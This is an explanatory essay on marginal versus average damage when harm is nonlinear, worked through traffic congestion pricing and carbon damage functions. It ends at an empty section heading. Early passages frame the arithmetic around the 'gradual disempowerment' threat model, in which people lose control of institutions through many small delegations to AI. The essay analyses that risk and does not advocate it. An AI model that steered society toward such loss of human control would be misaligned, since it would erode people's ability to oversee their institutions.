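# Marginal versus average damage when aggregate harm is nonlinear: from carbon emissions to decisions delegated to AI

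## What are marginal and average damage, and why do they differ?

Average damage is the total harm an activity does divided by the amount of the activity. Marginal damage is the harm that one more small unit adds. Economists use both measures for pollution, traffic and other cases where many small acts add to a common harm. The two are equal at every level of activity only if harm is proportional to the amount of activity. When total harm rises faster than activity, the next unit usually does more harm than the average unit has done, so the average underestimates the harm of adding another unit. When harm levels off as activity grows, the average tends to overestimate it.

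The same arithmetic has a newer use in studying delegated decisions, which are decisions that a person or institution used to make and now leaves to an AI system. Most of them look harmless on their own. A bank that lets an AI system decide one small loan gives up almost nothing and can take the task back the next day. But if a society delegates most of its lending, hiring and administration, its people might no longer control the institutions they live under. That could happen because many small harms add up, or because later delegations do more harm than earlier ones. Anyone deciding whether to delegate one more decision would want to know which explanation is right.

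Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do. In their view, these social systems have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought, and that dependence weakens as machines replace people. They think the loss could become irreversible. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two accounts of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. A taxonomy of AI risks, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), classifies gradual loss of control as "non-linear",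 describing it as a build-up of lesser disruptions that weakens society until some critical event triggers a catastrophe. But nobody appears to have measured how the harm grows with the number of decisions delegated.

People decide about one act at a time, so it is useful to have a figure for the harm from each act. A firm that considers automating its purchasing can see the wages it would save, but not how much it would contribute to a loss of human influence that affects everybody, because that loss has no market price. A shadow price is a value that analysts assign to one unit of something without a market price, for use in such decisions. The best-known example is the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. A shadow price for delegation would let the firm compare the harm with the wages saved. It would have to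 measure the harm from delegating the next decision, which may be above or below the average, depending on the shape of the harm curve.

### Four measures of harm

If q is the quantity of an activity and D(q) is the total damage it does, average damage is D(q)/q. Marginal damage is the slope of total damage, D′(q), which is the extra harm per unit from a very small addition. Incremental damage is the total extra harm from adding m units, D(q+m) − D(q).

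A total damage curve is convex if its slope rises as the quantity grows, linear if the slope stays constant, and concave if the slope falls. Traffic gives a convex curve in the standard formulas. Litter gives a linear one if each piece costs the same to pick up. Scratches on a new car probably give a concave one, since the first lowers the resale price more than the twentieth.

The simplest convex example is D(q) = q². In whole units it runs as follows.

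| Units so far | Total damage | Average damage | Added by the last unit | Added by the next unit | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 19 | 21 | 20 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 199 | 201 | 200 |

If harm equals the square of the number of units, ten units do 100 of harm, an average of 10 each. The tenth unit adds 19, and an eleventh would add 21. Marginal damage at ten units, the slope of the harm curve, is 20, midway between the two. By a hundred units, the difference between the slope and the harm added by one more unit hardly matters. But going from ten units to fifteen adds 125 of harm, or 25 per unit rather than 20, because the slope rises as units are added.

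Interaction between units can produce this curve. Suppose each unit does 1 of harm by itself, and each pair of units does 2 more by interfering with each other. Ten units contain 45 pairs, so their total harm is 10 + 90 = 100. An eleventh unit, identical to the others, does 1 by itself and forms ten new pairs, so it adds 1 + 20 = 21.

### The ratio of marginal to average damage

The damage elasticity is the percentage rise in total damage when the quantity rises by one percent. It turns out to equal marginal damage divided by average damage, and the derivation takes three steps. A small increase dq in the quantity adds D′(q)·dq of harm. As a proportion of the existing total, that is D′(q)·dq / D(q). Dividing by the proportional increase in the quantity, dq/q, gives

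elasticity = [D′(q)·dq / D(q)] ÷ [dq / q] = D′(q) ÷ [D(q)/q].

For a power curve, D(q) = aqⁿ, marginal damage is naqⁿ⁻¹ and average damage is aqⁿ⁻¹, so their ratio is n at every quantity. The next small unit does twice the average harm if damage grows with the square of quantity, three times if it grows with the cube, and half if it grows with the square root. For example, when D = q², increasing q by one percent from 10 to 10.1 raises damage from 100 to 102.01, or about two percent.

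The constant a cancels, so we can calculate the ratio from how steeply harm rises, without knowing how large the harm is. This is convenient but can mislead, because a ratio of 2 means only that marginal damage is twice the average, and the average could be very small or very large. Turning the ratio into a price still requires an estimate of the total harm.

Few real harms follow a pure power curve. Often part of the harm is plainly proportional to the quantity, so that D(q) = bq + aqⁿ. If s stands for the share of total damage that comes from the power term, the ratio becomes

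(b + naqⁿ⁻¹) / (b + aqⁿ⁻¹) = 1 + (n − 1)s.

A linear term in the damage function brings the ratio of marginal to average damage closer to 1. If D = 10q + q², then at ten units the average damage is 20 and the marginal damage is 30, a ratio of 1.5, whereas q² alone would give 2. The ratio is about 1.09 at one unit and 1.9 at ninety. An analyst who finds a steep exponent in one component of a harm and applies it to the whole will therefore overstate marginal damage relative to the average.

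### When marginal damage exceeds average damage

Marginal damage exceeds average damage at every positive quantity if the total damage curve, D, is strictly convex from zero and there is no harm at zero. Because D(0) = 0, average damage at a quantity q is the mean of all the slopes of the curve between zero and q. Strict convexity means the slope rises throughout that range, so the slope at q, which is the marginal damage, is higher than the mean.

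A fixed initial harm can make average damage exceed marginal damage, even when marginal damage is rising. Suppose that building a road drains a wetland, a harm of 400, before the first car arrives, and that q cars then add a harm of q². At ten cars, the total is 500, the average is 50, and the marginal damage is only 20. At twenty cars, the average and marginal damage are both 40. At thirty, marginal damage is 60 and the average is about 43. If the tenth driver were charged the average, most of the charge would be for the wetland, which is lost whether or not that driver uses the road.

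A curve with no fixed harm can behave the same way if it is concave at low quantities and convex later. Its slope may be rising but still be below the average, because the early units did more harm and raised that average. Evidence that a harm is accelerating therefore does not by itself show that the next unit does more harm than the average unit has done.

### A crowded road

Traffic supplies a worked case with an established formula. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, describe the function that planners use most, which the US Bureau of Public Roads developed:

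t = t₀[1 + 0.15(v/c)⁴].

Here t is the travel time, t₀ the time on an empty road, v the number of vehicles that want to use the road in a given period, and c its "practical capacity". This usually means the flow at which service drops to a middling grade, not the physical limit of the road. When v exceeds c, queues form. The values 0.15 and 4 are the common defaults when nobody has fitted the formula to local data. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) uses the function to model six US cities.

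Suppose a road takes ten minutes to drive when empty and has a practical capacity of 2,200 vehicles an hour. At capacity, v/c is 1, and each driver loses 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 minutes to congestion. One more vehicle lengthens everyone else's trip by the slope of the formula, t₀ × 0.15 × 4 × v³/c⁴. Multiplying this by the v vehicles affected gives a total delay to others of t₀ × 0.6 × (v/c)⁴, or 6 minutes. That is about a sixth of a second for each of the 2,200 vehicles, which helps to explain why no one notices it.

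The extra vehicle thus adds 7.5 minutes of delay in all, five times the average of 1.5 minutes. The elasticity result gives the same answer, because total delay is v times something proportional to v⁴, which makes it proportional to v⁵. The ratio is the same at other traffic volumes. At half of capacity, a driver loses under 6 seconds and adds about 22 seconds to the other drivers' total delay. At one and a half times capacity, the driver loses 7.6 minutes and adds 30 minutes to the others' total.

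The ratio of marginal to average damage depends on what counts as the harm. If it is the whole journey time rather than only the delay, the average at capacity is 11.5 minutes and the marginal figure is 17.5, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 5. The ratio is lower because every trip takes ten minutes even on an empty road, which adds a linear part to the total harm.

The economist William Vickrey derived the general version in *Pricing as a Tool in Coordination of Local Transportation* (1965). He let the average delay be z = aqᵏ, where q is the traffic volume, and obtained a marginal cost of (k + 1)z. He noted that a fixed k fitted the available data remarkably well between roughly 60 and 95 percent of capacity, but that the right k is lower in light traffic and grows without bound close to capacity. Applying a constant exponent far outside the range where it fits is therefore a guess.

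### The case for a charge at the margin

A driver choosing a route compares journey times. These include the driver's own delay of 1.5 minutes, which is the average, but not the 6 minutes that fall on other people, so drivers ignore that larger part. Economists call harm that one person's decision imposes on others who had no say in it an external cost, or externality.

An example from Boyles and colleagues shows the waste this can cause. In one hour, 7,000 drivers must travel between two places. They can take the ten-minute road just described or a longer one that takes twenty minutes when empty and has a capacity of 4,400. Each driver wants the quicker route, so 3,624 end up on the short road and 3,376 on the long one, where both take about 21 minutes and no driver can gain by switching. But by the same formula, one more driver delays the others by a total of about 44 minutes on the short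 road and 4 on the long one. A driver who moved from the short road to the long one would add almost nothing to their own journey and save the other drivers about 40 minutes in total. Total travel time is lowest with about 2,870 drivers on the short road and 4,130 on the long one, which cuts the average journey from 21 minutes to 19.

How much travel time such neglect adds depends on how steeply travel time rises with traffic. Boyles and colleagues prove that if the rise is linear on every road, self-interested route choice adds at most a third to the lowest achievable total. If travel time approaches infinity as a road fills, the increase has no upper limit. In actual cities the increase seems to be small, and the textbook gives a usual figure of a few percent, with studies of Istanbul and Chicago as examples.

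The remedy is named after Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist. Pigou wrote in *The Economics of Welfare* that self-interest tends to equalise what resources yield to their investors across different uses, but will not equalise what they yield to society where the two differ. He proposed that the state close the gap with "extraordinary encouragements" or "extraordinary restraints", most obviously bounties and taxes, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Pigouvian Taxes and Bounties* (2017). A tax equal to the marginal external cost makes the decision-maker face the whole cost of the decision.

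Pigou's first edition, of 1920, also contains an example of two roads and a tax on the more crowded one. According to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou meant it to illustrate a claim about industries with diminishing returns and had explicitly set externalities aside, though later writers have often taken it as the origin of congestion charging. Frank Knight showed in 1924 that the claim was wrong and that a private owner of the crowded road would set an efficient price, and Pigou dropped the example. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s to illustrate congestion charging and, following Vickrey's lead, have argued for such charges ever since, as Arnott (2005) recounts in *City Tolls*.

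The driver should be charged only for the external part of marginal damage, since they already bear the rest. On the ten-minute road at capacity, the external part is 6 of the 7.5 minutes. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* values time at 30 cents a minute, which makes the charge $1.80.

A charge changes the traffic, so the Minneapolis Fed's *Primer on Congestion Pricing* sets the toll at the gap between social and private cost at the efficient level of traffic, not the present one. In the two-road example, each additional driver on the short road takes up 44 minutes of other people's time when there is no toll. Under the best traffic pattern, the figure is about 17 minutes on the short road and 9 on the long road, and the tolls should equal the value of that time. The 8-minute difference between them just offsets the time the short road saves, so drivers have no reason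 to crowd back onto it. Tolls worth 44 minutes on the short road and 4 on the long road would push far too many drivers off the short road.

Vickrey wanted prices to follow marginal cost as closely as possible by time and place, and gave an example of how an average can mislead. In it, a road costs $1.00 per rush-hour passenger and 20 cents per passenger at other times, while public transit costs a quarter less in both periods. If one-fifth of road passengers but half of transit passengers travel during rush hour, the average cost per passenger is 36 cents for the road and 45 cents for transit, even though transit is cheaper in both periods.

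Charging every unit its marginal damage collects q × D′(q), which generally differs from the total harm. For a power curve, it is n times the total. With D = q², charging ten units 20 each collects 200, while the harm is only 100. On the road at capacity, the marginal delay of 7.5 minutes multiplied by 2,200 drivers is 16,500 minutes, but the total delay is 3,300. The drivers already bear 3,300 of the 16,500 minutes in their own lost time, and a toll worth 6 minutes each would collect the equivalent of the other 13,200. If the damage curve is concave, a marginal charge collects less than the total harm.

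The surplus arises because each marginal figure measures the effect of one unit with all the others in place. In the example with pairs, removing any one of the ten units would cut the harm by 19. Those ten reductions add up to 190 because the harm from each pair is counted twice, once for each member. Shares of blame ought to add up to the total harm, so ten identical units would bear 10 each, the average. If ten firms had each added one unit, 21 would be the right figure for an eleventh firm deciding whether to add another, but a poor basis for dividing the harm of 100 among the first ten.

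## Does the damage from carbon emissions rise faster than emissions?

Damage from carbon emissions probably does rise faster than emissions, though less steeply than the best-known economic model assumes. Emissions add carbon dioxide to the air, the added carbon dioxide warms the planet, and warming reduces economic output. The effect could accelerate at one step and level off at another, so the overall relationship depends on all three steps together. Economists have studied these steps for more than thirty years, so carbon is a good case for testing the arithmetic that pricing delegated decisions would require.

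### How curves combine along a chain

Let E be total emissions to date, A the carbon they have added to the air, T the warming, and L(T) the share of output lost. Total damage, as a share of output, is then D(E) = L(T(A(E))). By the chain rule of calculus, marginal damage is the product of the slopes of the links:

D′(E) = L′(T) × T′(A) × A′(E).

To compare this with average damage, D/E, multiply both sides by E/D and regroup the terms on the right:

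E·D′(E)/D = [T·L′(T)/L] × [A·T′(A)/T] × [E·A′(E)/A].

The left-hand side is the damage elasticity, and each bracket is the elasticity of one link. So the ratio of marginal to average damage for the whole chain is the product of the three link elasticities.

Suppose the loss of output rises with the square of warming, an elasticity of 2. If warming rose with the square root of the added carbon (an elasticity of ½), and added carbon rose in proportion to emissions (an elasticity of 1), the elasticity of damage with respect to emissions would be 2 × ½ × 1 = 1. The next tonne would do average harm, even though damage rises faster than warming. If warming rose in proportion to the added carbon instead, the elasticity would be 2, and the next tonne would do twice the average harm.

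The same check applies to delegation. Harm might rise steeply as people lose control of an institution. But if each delegated decision removed less control than the one before, ten of them could still do no more than ten times the harm of one.

### The damage function in DICE-2023

The Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, or DICE, joins a model of economic growth to a simple model of the climate. William Nordhaus first developed it around 1990, and it remains the standard reference point. In the 2023 version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, put the share of world output lost each year at

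L = 0.003467 T²,

where T is warming in degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial level. Economists call an equation of this kind a damage function.

| Warming | Loss of output | Average loss per degree | Marginal loss per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 0.78% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| 3 °C | 3.12% | 1.04% | 2.08% |
| 4 °C | 5.55% | 1.39% | 2.77% |

At 3 °C of warming, average damage is 1.04 percent of output per degree, while marginal damage is 2.08 percent per degree. Warming from 3 °C to 4 °C costs a further 2.43 percent of output.

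The ratio of 2 follows entirely from the exponent, which Barrage and Nordhaus assumed after consulting earlier reviews. Their new work was to estimate the loss at 3 °C. They added 1.62 percent from a synthesis of published studies, 1 percent from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 percent from their own judgement to cover everything the literature leaves out. Because all three are losses at the same temperature, their sum sets the height of the damage curve but not its shape.

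Barrage and Nordhaus also warn that they calibrated the equation for warming of 1 to 4 °C and that evidence beyond that range is very limited. The equation's estimate of a 12.5 percent loss at 6 °C is therefore an extrapolation. The equation also does not directly count harm that depends on how fast the planet warms or how long it stays warm.

### What a steeper curve does to the carbon price

Much of the argument in climate economics is about the exponent. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the damage function as the most contested part of climate-economy models, and its convexity as one of the most important influences on the best carbon tax. The next table shows why, with each row giving a power curve that passes through the DICE-2023 loss of 3.12 percent at 3 °C.

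| Exponent | Loss at 1 °C | Loss at 3 °C | Marginal loss per degree at 3 °C | Loss at 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04% | 3.12% | 1.04% | 6.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.60% | 3.12% | 1.56% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.35% | 3.12% | 2.08% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 3.12% | 4.16% | 49.9% |

Economists who agreed about the harm at 3 °C could therefore differ by a factor of four on the harm from a little more warming. At 6 °C they would disagree about whether the economy loses a sixteenth of its output or half. The economist Martin Weitzman thought DICE greatly understated the damage at high temperatures, and he proposed a damage function that also halves output at 6 °C. It adds a term in which temperature is raised to the power 6.76.

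In a two-sector growth model, burning a non-renewable fuel builds up a stock of pollution that destroys capital. The social cost of carbon in this model depends on the highest power in the damage curve. Within 14 years, the cost per unit of output is more than ten times as high with a quartic curve, whose highest term is a fourth power, as with a linear one.

Part of that gap was there from the start, because the modellers set the value for 2010 at $20 per tonne of carbon under the linear curve and $120 under the quartic. When they instead started the curves from the same value, the quartic path still diverged substantially, but the linear and quadratic paths were almost identical. So once economists agree on what a tonne costs today, moderate convexity may change its future cost very little, though extreme convexity changes it a great deal.

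### Why the harm per tonne might stay constant

*Optimal Taxes on Fossil Fuel in General Equilibrium* (Golosov, Hassler and colleagues, 2014) seems to contradict this, because in its model the harm from one more tonne of carbon, as a share of GDP, does not depend on how much carbon is already in the air.

Their argument begins with the link from carbon to warming. Climate scientists usually approximate warming by the logarithm of the carbon concentration, so that each doubling adds the same amount of heat. With 581 billion tonnes of carbon in the pre-industrial air and 3 °C of warming per doubling,

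T = 3 × log₂(1 + A/581).

The first 581 billion tonnes of carbon added to the air cause 3 °C of warming, and the next 3 °C takes another 1,162 billion tonnes. Each added tonne therefore warms the planet less than the one before, although each added degree does more damage.

If damage grows as the square of warming, these two tendencies nearly cancel over a wide range of concentrations. An extra tonne in the air does exactly as much harm at four times the pre-industrial concentration as at twice, and the harm peaks between those levels at only 6 percent more. The tendencies cancel less closely at lower concentrations. At one and a half times the pre-industrial level, roughly where the world is now, an extra tonne does 22 percent less harm than at double.

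Marginal damage stays above average damage well after it has begun to fall, because the average includes the less damaging early tonnes. The ratio of marginal to average damage is about 1.6 at one and a half times the pre-industrial concentration, 1.4 at double and 1.1 at four times.

Golosov and colleagues used the damage function that Nordhaus was using at the time to plot the share of output that survives as carbon in the air rises from 600 to 3,000 billion tonnes. The curve is "first concave, then convex", so damage, the share of output lost, is first convex and then concave. Neither bend is large, and they replaced the curve with a simpler one in which the surviving share is e^(−γA). Under this formula, every extra billion tonnes of carbon in the air removes the same fraction, γ, of the remaining output, regardless of how much carbon is already there.

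Carbon stays in the air for a long time, so the cost of a tonne is the sum of its effects over many years. Golosov and colleagues add them up as follows:

harm per tonne ÷ GDP = γ × [p/(1 − β) + (1 − p)k/(1 − (1 − d)β)].

Here β is the weight given to the next decade relative to this one. They set p, the share of an emission that stays in the air more or less forever, at 0.2. Of the remainder, a share k = 0.393 outlasts the first decade or so and then shrinks by d = 2.28 percent per decade. If people discount the future at 1.5 percent a year, β is 0.86 and the bracket comes to 3.39. The discounted damage from a tonne then equals the undiscounted damage it would do if all of it stayed in the air for 3.39 decades and then vanished.

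Their central value for γ is 0.00002379 per billion tonnes. Multiplying by 3.39 and by world output of $700 trillion a decade gives about $57 per tonne of carbon, or about $15 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The calculation has no term for accumulated emissions, so the price in dollars rises over time only because the economy grows.

Golosov and colleagues need several assumptions for this. The value people place on extra consumption must be inversely proportional to how much they already consume, so that when output doubles, the damage doubles but each dollar of it matters half as much. Households must save a constant share of their income. The fraction of each tonne of carbon that stays in the air must not depend on how much was emitted before. They show that the formula still holds approximately when they relax some of the economic assumptions, but the assumption about carbon staying in the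 air is more of a problem.

### Warming in proportion to emissions

The oceans absorb much of the carbon dioxide that people emit. As Golosov and colleagues explain, this makes the water more acidic, which limits how much more it can take up. Each ton emitted later therefore leaves more carbon in the air than a ton emitted earlier. This convex link between emissions and concentration works against the tendency of each further increase in concentration to add less warming.

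Climate scientists have found that these two departures from proportionality largely offset each other. In 2009 Myles Allen and colleagues reported, from a set of carbon-cycle simulations, that total emissions to date predict warming very well. Golosov and colleagues cite the result in a footnote and accept that it can be seen as an improvement on models like Nordhaus's, but say their own model goes only part of the way towards it. By 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was calling the relationship between cumulative emissions and warming up to 2100 "almost linear".

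In the model of Golosov and colleagues, each added ton of carbon in the atmosphere causes less warming than the last, which offsets the increasing damage from each added degree. In the climate simulations, the oceans' weakening uptake of carbon cancels this decline in warming per ton, leaving nothing to offset the increasing damage. The elasticities of the two physical links, from emissions to atmospheric carbon and from atmospheric carbon to temperature, multiply to about 1, so the elasticity of damage with respect to emissions is about the same as its elasticity with respect to temperature.

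Suppose every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.5 °C, so that six trillion tonnes bring 3 °C of warming. Under the DICE-2023 damage function, those six trillion tonnes reduce output by an average of 0.52 percent per trillion, while a small further emission reduces it at a rate of 1.04 percent per trillion. The marginal damage is again twice the average.

It would fall again if damage were closer to proportional to temperature. Once the physical links are accounted for, whether damage rises faster than emissions depends on the exponent that Barrage and Nordhaus assumed.

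### The evidence on curvature

The broadest recent attempt to estimate the exponent gives a lower figure than theirs. Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, pooled 105 estimates of global damage from 38 studies and tried exponents in steps of 0.1. An exponent of 1.5 fitted best. Their preferred equation for the loss, in percent of GDP, has three parts:

- 0.622 T^1.5 for ordinary damage
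- 1.775 T^1.5 more for studies that include catastrophes
- 1.997 T more for studies in which warming slows economic growth

If warming slows growth, each year's loss carries over into the next, so the total can be much larger than if warming only lowers the level of output. But the growth term in this equation is linear in temperature and makes the curve straighter. The ratios in the table below follow from the equation.

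| Damage included | Loss at 3 °C | Marginal ÷ average damage at 3 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage only | 3.2% | 1.50 |
| Ordinary damage and slower growth | 9.2% | 1.18 |
| Ordinary damage and catastrophes | 12.5% | 1.50 |
| All three | 18.5% | 1.34 |

The loss varies almost sixfold across these rows, while the ratio stays between 1.18 and 1.5. Howard and Sterner also weight the uncertain parts by their probability. That gives a loss of 7.1 to 12.6 percent at 3 °C and a ratio of about 1.25 to 1.36, depending on whether they count only tipping points or catastrophes more broadly.

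These ratios are uncertain because the standard error on the catastrophe term is larger than the term itself, and the growth term is only weakly significant. The pool also mixes statistical studies with expert surveys and the output of economic models, so the pooled exponent partly reflects any damage curves the modellers assumed.

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz have since retracted one study in the pool, "The economic commitment of climate change", which *Nature* published in 2024 and corrected that July. They retracted it in December 2025 after two published critiques. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the journal judged their revisions too extensive for another correction, and they planned to submit a new version. They told Retraction Watch that they broadly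 agreed with the criticisms and had corrected the economic data and the method.

Howard and Sterner repeated their analysis with replacements for the retracted estimates. The coefficient for ordinary damage hardly changed, but the growth coefficient fell by about half in most versions and was no longer statistically significant in any version. In one version, the loss at 3 °C, including the effect of slower growth, fell from 9.2 percent to about 6.3 percent. The ratio of marginal to average damage rose slightly, from 1.18 to 1.25, because the growth part of the damage, which shrank, is linear. The retraction therefore weakens the case for very large damage but not for convex damage.

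In a much larger estimate, damage is nearly proportional to warming. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024, revised January 2026) uses natural swings in global average temperature, whereas most earlier studies used each country's temperature. Bilal and Känzig argue that global temperature better predicts droughts, storms and other extremes. They estimate that one degree of permanent warming lowers world GDP by more than 20 percent in the long run. In their growth model, a gradual further 2 °C of warming by 2100 lowers it by 53 percent, or about 26 percent per degree.

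Their carbon prices show the same near-proportionality. The central estimate is more than $1,200 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and it ranges from $600 to $2,400 as they vary climate sensitivity by a factor of two. If damage rose with the square of warming, doubling the warming from each tonne would quadruple the harm from the next one, but in their estimates the harm only doubles. A very high carbon price can come from a steep straight line as well as from a convex damage curve.

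But Bilal and Känzig did not set out to measure curvature. The temperature swings in their data are small, and they assume the relationship they find also holds for warming outside that range. If their method is sound, their near-linear result is good evidence about the damage from the first degree of warming, but much weaker evidence about how the damage from the third degree compares.

Other recent work is consistent with either shape. Climate Impact Lab's *FlexDamage* (2026) fits each region's damage with a linear and a squared temperature term. Where both terms are harmful, the ratio of marginal to average damage is between 1 and 2. *Economic Output Under a Warming Climate* (2026) finds a non-linear relationship between temperature and output in 38 OECD countries from 1995 to 2024, but wealthy countries are a poor guide to the world total. *Developing data-driven damage and adaptation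 functions for Integrated Assessment Models* builds a global curve from separate estimates for flooding, health, energy, labour and tourism. The result is close to a curve that Howard and Sterner published in 2017, when they still used the square of temperature.

Some researchers use several damage functions instead of choosing one shape. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) averages nine, giving more weight to those that fit the published estimates better. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) draws on a meta-analysis that fitted seven functions to 69 estimates. The likeliest of the seven implies a loss of about 2.1 percent at 3 °C, a third below the DICE-2023 figure. The paper also tests an alternative in which 3 °C of warming cuts annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points, which adds up to far more damage over time. In *A meta-analysis of the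 total economic impact of climate change*, Tol (2022) rejects growth effects that depend on the level of temperature as inconsistent with the rest of the climate literature, though he accepts in principle that a change in temperature can affect growth.

Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, used economic history to compare these curves. They started with the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts for 2011 to 2019, which don't account for future weather, and checked whether including the losses predicted by various damage functions brought the forecasts closer to actual growth. The best functions removed up to 6 percent of the forecast error, mostly because the Fund's forecasts were too optimistic on average, so any function that predicted general losses would have helped. The most severe functions implied that several economies should have shrunk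 when they actually grew.

That test can expose an implausibly large estimate, but it does little to identify the exponent. For warming from 1 °C to 1.5 °C, the curves in the earlier table with exponents of 1, 1.5 and 2 predict further losses of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.43 percent of output. These predictions differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, spread over the years that the warming takes. By comparison, the Fund's forecasts of growth per person are wrong by an average of 2.8 percentage points after one year.

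## From what starting point, and over how many acts, is the cost measured?

The extra harm from one more unit depends on the total amount of the activity. When harm lasts, that total includes future activity. A tonne of carbon dioxide released today will still be warming the planet when the air holds more of the gas, so an economist who prices it needs a forecast of later emissions as well as a record of past ones. The extra harm also depends on how many units a single decision adds. One driver choosing a road can treat the rest of the traffic as fixed, but a company whose navigation app directs thousands of drivers has to account for how its directions change the traffic.

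### Harm that lasts

Let S be the stock of an activity's effects, meaning everything people have added so far minus whatever has faded. If the damage in each period depends on S, one more unit today raises today's stock by one and each later stock by the part of the unit that survives. The marginal damage is then a sum of slopes:

marginal damage today = D′(S₀) + βφ·D′(S₁) + β²φ²·D′(S₂) + …

The baseline consists of S₀, the stock now, and S₁ and S₂, the stocks that analysts expect in later periods. Here φ is the share of the effect that survives from one period to the next, and β is the weight given to harm one period later. If none of the effect survives, as with a traffic jam that clears overnight, φ is zero and only the first term remains.

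In a two-period example with no fading or discounting, damage in each period is D = S², where S is the stock, so marginal damage is 2S. If the stock is 10 in both periods, one more unit today adds 20 + 20 = 40 to total damage. If the stock will grow from 10 to 20 in the second period, the same unit adds 20 + 40 = 60. The extra 20 comes entirely from what other people will do later. If damage were linear, expected growth would make no difference. If damage were concave, such as D = √S, expected growth would reduce the damage from today's unit from 0.32 to 0.27.

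Recovery weakens this link between periods. If half of the unit's effect fades before the second period, the two costs fall to 30 and 40. The inherited stock also matters less, because a stock of 100 shrinks to 50 after one period and to about 3 after five.

Slow recovery increases the harm from each unit in two ways: the unit lasts longer, and it adds to a larger stock. Suppose people add 10 units in every period. If everything fades before the next period, the stock is always 10 and each unit does 20 of harm. If half fades, the stock settles at 20, and a new unit does 40 of harm in its first period, 20 in the second, 10 in the third and so on, for a total of 80. If only a tenth fades, the stock settles at 100 and each unit eventually does 2,000 of harm. That is 25 times as much as when half fades, because each unit lasts five times as long and adds to a stock five times as large.

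Delegating loan decisions to an AI system has little lasting effect on a bank that can take them back the next day, but much more on one that has dismissed its loan officers.

### Why the official carbon price rises over time

The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated a sum of this kind for its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). Analysts ran 10,000 simulations out to the year 2300, each with different randomly drawn values for population, income, emissions and the climate's response. They recorded the discounted damage from an extra tonne in each simulation and took the mean. They did this with three damage functions and averaged the three means. The discount rate averaged a chosen figure over the first decade, then rose and fell with economic growth in each simulation.

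| Year of emission | Starting rate 2.5% | Starting rate 2.0% | Starting rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |
| 2080 | $280 | $410 | $600 |

All values are in 2020 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. At the 2 percent discount rate, a tonne emitted in 2080 costs slightly more than twice as much as one emitted in 2020.

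Each figure is the harm discounted to the year of the emission, not to the present. Discounted to 2020 at a constant 2 percent a year, the $410 for a tonne emitted in 2080 is worth about $125. Delaying a tonne's emission from 2020 to 2080 would therefore cut its present cost by about a third, even though the listed figure more than doubles.

EPA gives two reasons for the rise. Later emissions affect physical and economic systems already under more stress from climate change, and people will pay more to avoid damage as their incomes grow. Only the first reason concerns the shape of the harm curve, so a price that rose only because incomes grew would not be evidence of convexity.

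In *The Time Evolution of the Social Cost of Carbon*, Anthoff, Rose and colleagues (2011) separated the causes in an older model called FUND by switching off one feature at a time and recalculating the cost of emissions between 2010 and 2100. Their values are in 1995 dollars per tonne of carbon, and a tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Assumption about damage | Cost of a tonne emitted in 2010 | Change from 2010 to 2100 |
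|---|---|---|
| Standard model | $30.30 | rises 2.2% a year |
| Depends on climate only, not income | $5.15 | rises 1.3% a year |
| Proportional to GDP | $75.00 | rises 2.6% a year |
| Linear in climate change | $2.41 | falls to −$18.80 |

With the effect of income removed, the cost still roughly triples over the ninety years because the climate worsens, compared with a sevenfold rise in the standard model. In the standard model, economic growth increases the damage but also makes people less vulnerable to some of it, such as infectious disease, so the cost grows more slowly than when all damage keeps pace with GDP.

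When Anthoff and colleagues made every impact linear (last row), the cost of an extra tonne fell over time and became a small benefit by 2100. They explain that each added tonne warms the planet less than the one before, and that development reduces vulnerability. In the standard model, convex damage outweighs both effects, so the cost rises. If warming is proportional to total emissions, their model probably understates how fast it rises.

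The discount rate affects the level of the cost much more than its growth. Anthoff and colleagues varied the rate at which people discount the future merely for being later. A tonne emitted in 2010 cost $186 at a rate of 0.1 percent a year, about 140 times the $1.33 it cost at 3 percent. The cost grew by 2.2 percent a year at the low rate and 3.9 percent at the high rate. Growth was faster at the high rate because that rate gives more weight to the early effects of warming, which in this model include benefits, such as lower heating bills and better crop growth, that later level off.

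Methane leaves the air much sooner than carbon dioxide. EPA's central value for a tonne of methane rises from $1,600 in 2020 to $6,800 in 2080, more than fourfold, while the value for carbon dioxide only doubles. One possible reason, based on the sum of slopes, is that methane does most of its harm under the conditions around the time it is emitted. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 lasts into the hotter decades, so its value already includes much of the effect of those later conditions.

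### What became of the official values

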